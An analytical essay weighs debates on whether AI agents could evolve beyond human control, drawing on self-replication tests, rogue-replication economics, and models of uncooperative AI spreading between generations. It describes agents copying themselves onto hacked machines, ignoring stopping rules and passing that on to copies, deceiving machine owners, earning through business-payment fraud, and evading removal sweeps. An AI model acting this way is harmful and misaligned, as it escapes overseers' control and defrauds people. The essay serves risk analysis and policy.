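Müller and colleagues accept the distinction between breeding and blind selection, but they worry that AI may soon move from the first to the second. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Such systems could cause a "major transition" in evolution, a change comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

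An AI population that evolved outside human control could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. The centre also warns that AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so a population that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people need.

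Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which had no bearing on whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which lets people control other species. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

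Chess programs are a poor comparison for coding agents, because skill at chess does not help a program break into a computer. In Palisade Research's tests, newer and more capable Claude and GPT models were much better than their predecessors at hacking into a machine and starting a copy there. Boudry may still be right that greater ability does not give a model the goal of escaping. But Palisade's agents copied themselves because someone told them to, and a criminal could give the same instruction.

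A second disagreement concerns testing. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system that people use a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is a risk, but notes that breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

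People other than developers also select AI models. When a company publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, businesses and criminals can all modify the model and pass on the versions they prefer. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of breeders shaped for different purposes, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. His argument is a good answer to a prediction about AI in general, but it is less reassuring about a single harmful variant that can spread without further help.

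The two sides largely agree about what would happen once AI copied itself freely. Müller and colleagues compare efforts to remove it to antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies are running, and ten of them can evade a removal tool that deletes 99 percent of the others in each sweep. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and all ten evaders remain. If these copies then multiply, most of the new population will be able to evade the tool.

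Boudry accepts this argument but expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, with people using well-behaved AI to hunt down AI that misbehaves. Computer viruses have not caused a true catastrophe in decades of such competition, and parasites rarely kill off their hosts. The comparison with parasites is limited, however, because a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly destroys what it lives on, whereas AI copies need computers and electricity. They would need to keep people unharmed only while people maintained those.

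Boudry's policy views are closer to those of Müller and colleagues than their argument suggests. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this principle leaves out the benefits people give up, and blames it for opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But he makes an exception for catastrophic risks and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

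### Whether the copies would vary enough

Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, warns that AI systems able to both replicate and vary would evolve by natural selection and could quickly spread beyond human control. Systems that only copy themselves exactly do not vary. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they reproduce without mutating.

A population could still begin with some variety if several different models, or several modified versions of one model, escaped. Selection could then make the most successful versions more common. But without new variants, this would stop once the best of the original versions had taken over, as Fisher's theorem implies.

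Continued evolution would need a source of new variation, and agents that edit their scaffolds could provide one. The Darwin Gödel Machine and ELITE show that agents can make useful edits to their own code, and Palisade's chain shows that an agent can install working copies on other machines. An agent that did both could pass on its edits. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this would be agent-directed evolution, in which agents decide how much effort to spend searching for better versions. Hintze's experiments suggest that this evolution could stop if copies that spent no resources on changing themselves took over.

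Boudry and Friederich argue that the evolution of intelligent agents would not be blind, because the agents would plan it. That would be true of a single agent, or of a group that coordinated all its reproduction. In a population of competing agents, each could plan its own descendants but could not decide which lineages survived. An agent might edit its code only to do its work better. If the edit also happened to make its copies harder to find, those copies would become more common even though no agent had planned it. Boudry and Friederich themselves think that how variants are selected matters more than where they come from.

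This also bears on Boudry's claim that today's language models cannot really deceive. In his view, deception requires something with a stake in the outcome, such as a gene that spreads because a moth's false markings help the moth reproduce. A deployed language model has no such stake because deceiving people does not determine whether it spreads. But if an agent's copies survived by deceiving the owners of the machines they ran on, deception would affect how far the agent spread. By Boudry's standard, that agent could come to deceive in the same sense as the moth.

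### When a single step is enough

Yudkowsky's conditions are what evolution needs to build complex adaptations, which takes many generations. A commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* pointed out in 2007 that a disaster might not require any new complexity. The commenter imagined tiny self-copying robots that keep reproducing until a separate circuit shuts them off. If a mutation leaves one robot's descendants without a working circuit, they can multiply without limit.

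A variant can spread quickly when its reproductive advantage is large. Suppose a million agents obey a rule to stop copying themselves, but one variant ignores it and doubles in number every day. Its descendants will outnumber the others in 20 days. The 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example do not apply here because the other agents have stopped reproducing.

In the commenter's second example, colonists spread through space, and a rare type that uses up shared resources to expand faster would eventually dominate the frontier. This requires no mutation, because selection only makes an existing type more common.

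The objection is sound, and it makes exact copying less reassuring. Encryption can protect a stopping rule from random errors, but it does not help if the rule is an ordinary instruction in an agent's prompt. Language models' output is partly random, so two agents with identical weights can respond differently to the same instruction. An agent that concluded the rule did not apply could record this in the notes it passes to its copies, which would make the change heritable.

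A single step can remove a restraint or spread a rare type, but it cannot give the agents abilities that none of them had. The damage therefore depends on what the agents could already do when the restraint failed.

### Who controls the computing power

In Harris's model of self-designing AI, people exert control by deciding which programs to run. They would lose that control over agents that obtained their own computers. If the agents paid rent for the machines, the number of copies they could run would depend on their income. Selection would then favour whatever earned the most, so fraud would spread if it paid better than honest work.

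In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether such a population could support itself. It found no decisive barrier to a population that could do as much work as thousands or even millions of people. One possible source of income is a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to persuade a business to pay them. METR estimated that agents with 5 percent of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At an assumed $2 an hour each, $200 million would rent about 11,000 data-centre processors for a year.

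The estimate shows what such agents could afford if they were as good at fraud as human criminals. They would also have to compete with those criminals and find companies willing to rent them processors. METR thought authorities could have trouble finding agents spread across many small, hidden sites.

More recent work suggests that agents may not need to rent data-centre processors. Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that a population on household devices could double in days, but they assume that small models will continue to improve. Palisade's results suggest another obstacle, since few machines on the internet are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the models it tested.

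Whether such a population lasted would depend on how quickly people removed the copies. If each copy needs ten days to obtain another machine and set up a successor, and survives for 20 days, it leaves two successors and the population grows. If defenders find copies after eight days on average, each might leave only 0.8 successors, and the population would shrink by about 90 percent over ten generations. Defenders therefore do not have to find every copy at once if they keep removing copies faster than new ones start and the copies do not get better at hiding.

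Regulators would also need to know when a system was nearing this point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeding and open ecosystems is hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks. It would examine the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot evolve alone might be able to with the right tools.

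### Behaviour that spreads without reproduction

A harmful trait could also spread through a population in which no agent reproduces. Hendrycks compares this to the way people pass on ideas by teaching and imitating one another. An AI system could likewise pick up selfish behaviour by imitating earlier systems. The behaviour would then be a replicator in Dawkins's broad sense.

A trait can spread by imitation without benefiting those who copy it. Hendrycks's example is Nazism, which spread from person to person even though it led to a war that killed millions of Germans, the people it was meant to benefit. Imitation would also make a trait harder to remove. If agents learned a way of cheating from one another, deleting the first agent to cheat would not stop the others.

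Traits can pass between generations of models in a similar way when AI systems help train their successors. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* divides the work AI does to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative work makes this harder. Each tends to produce more of its own kind. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Monitoring corrects some of the uncooperative work.

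A simplified version of EleutherAI's model shows why the uncooperative share can settle at a steady level. If 5 percent of cooperative work becomes uncooperative in each generation and monitoring corrects 15 percent of uncooperative work, the two flows balance when a quarter of the work is uncooperative. EleutherAI's central estimate is also about 25 percent, although in its full model uncooperative work weakens the monitoring. In the full model, halving the rate at which cooperative work becomes uncooperative would bring the share just below 10 percent, the threshold EleutherAI uses for high risk. Making uncooperative systems about 30 percent less effective at propagating themselves would do the same.

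EleutherAI treats whether uncooperative AI spreads better than cooperative AI as an open question. In its central estimate, neither has an advantage, whereas Hendrycks expects uncooperative AI to outcompete cooperative AI. Even without an advantage, the uncooperative share can become large through leakage alone. The 25 percent figure assumes that all AI misbehaviour propagates itself, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a small part of it does, the uncooperative share stays small.
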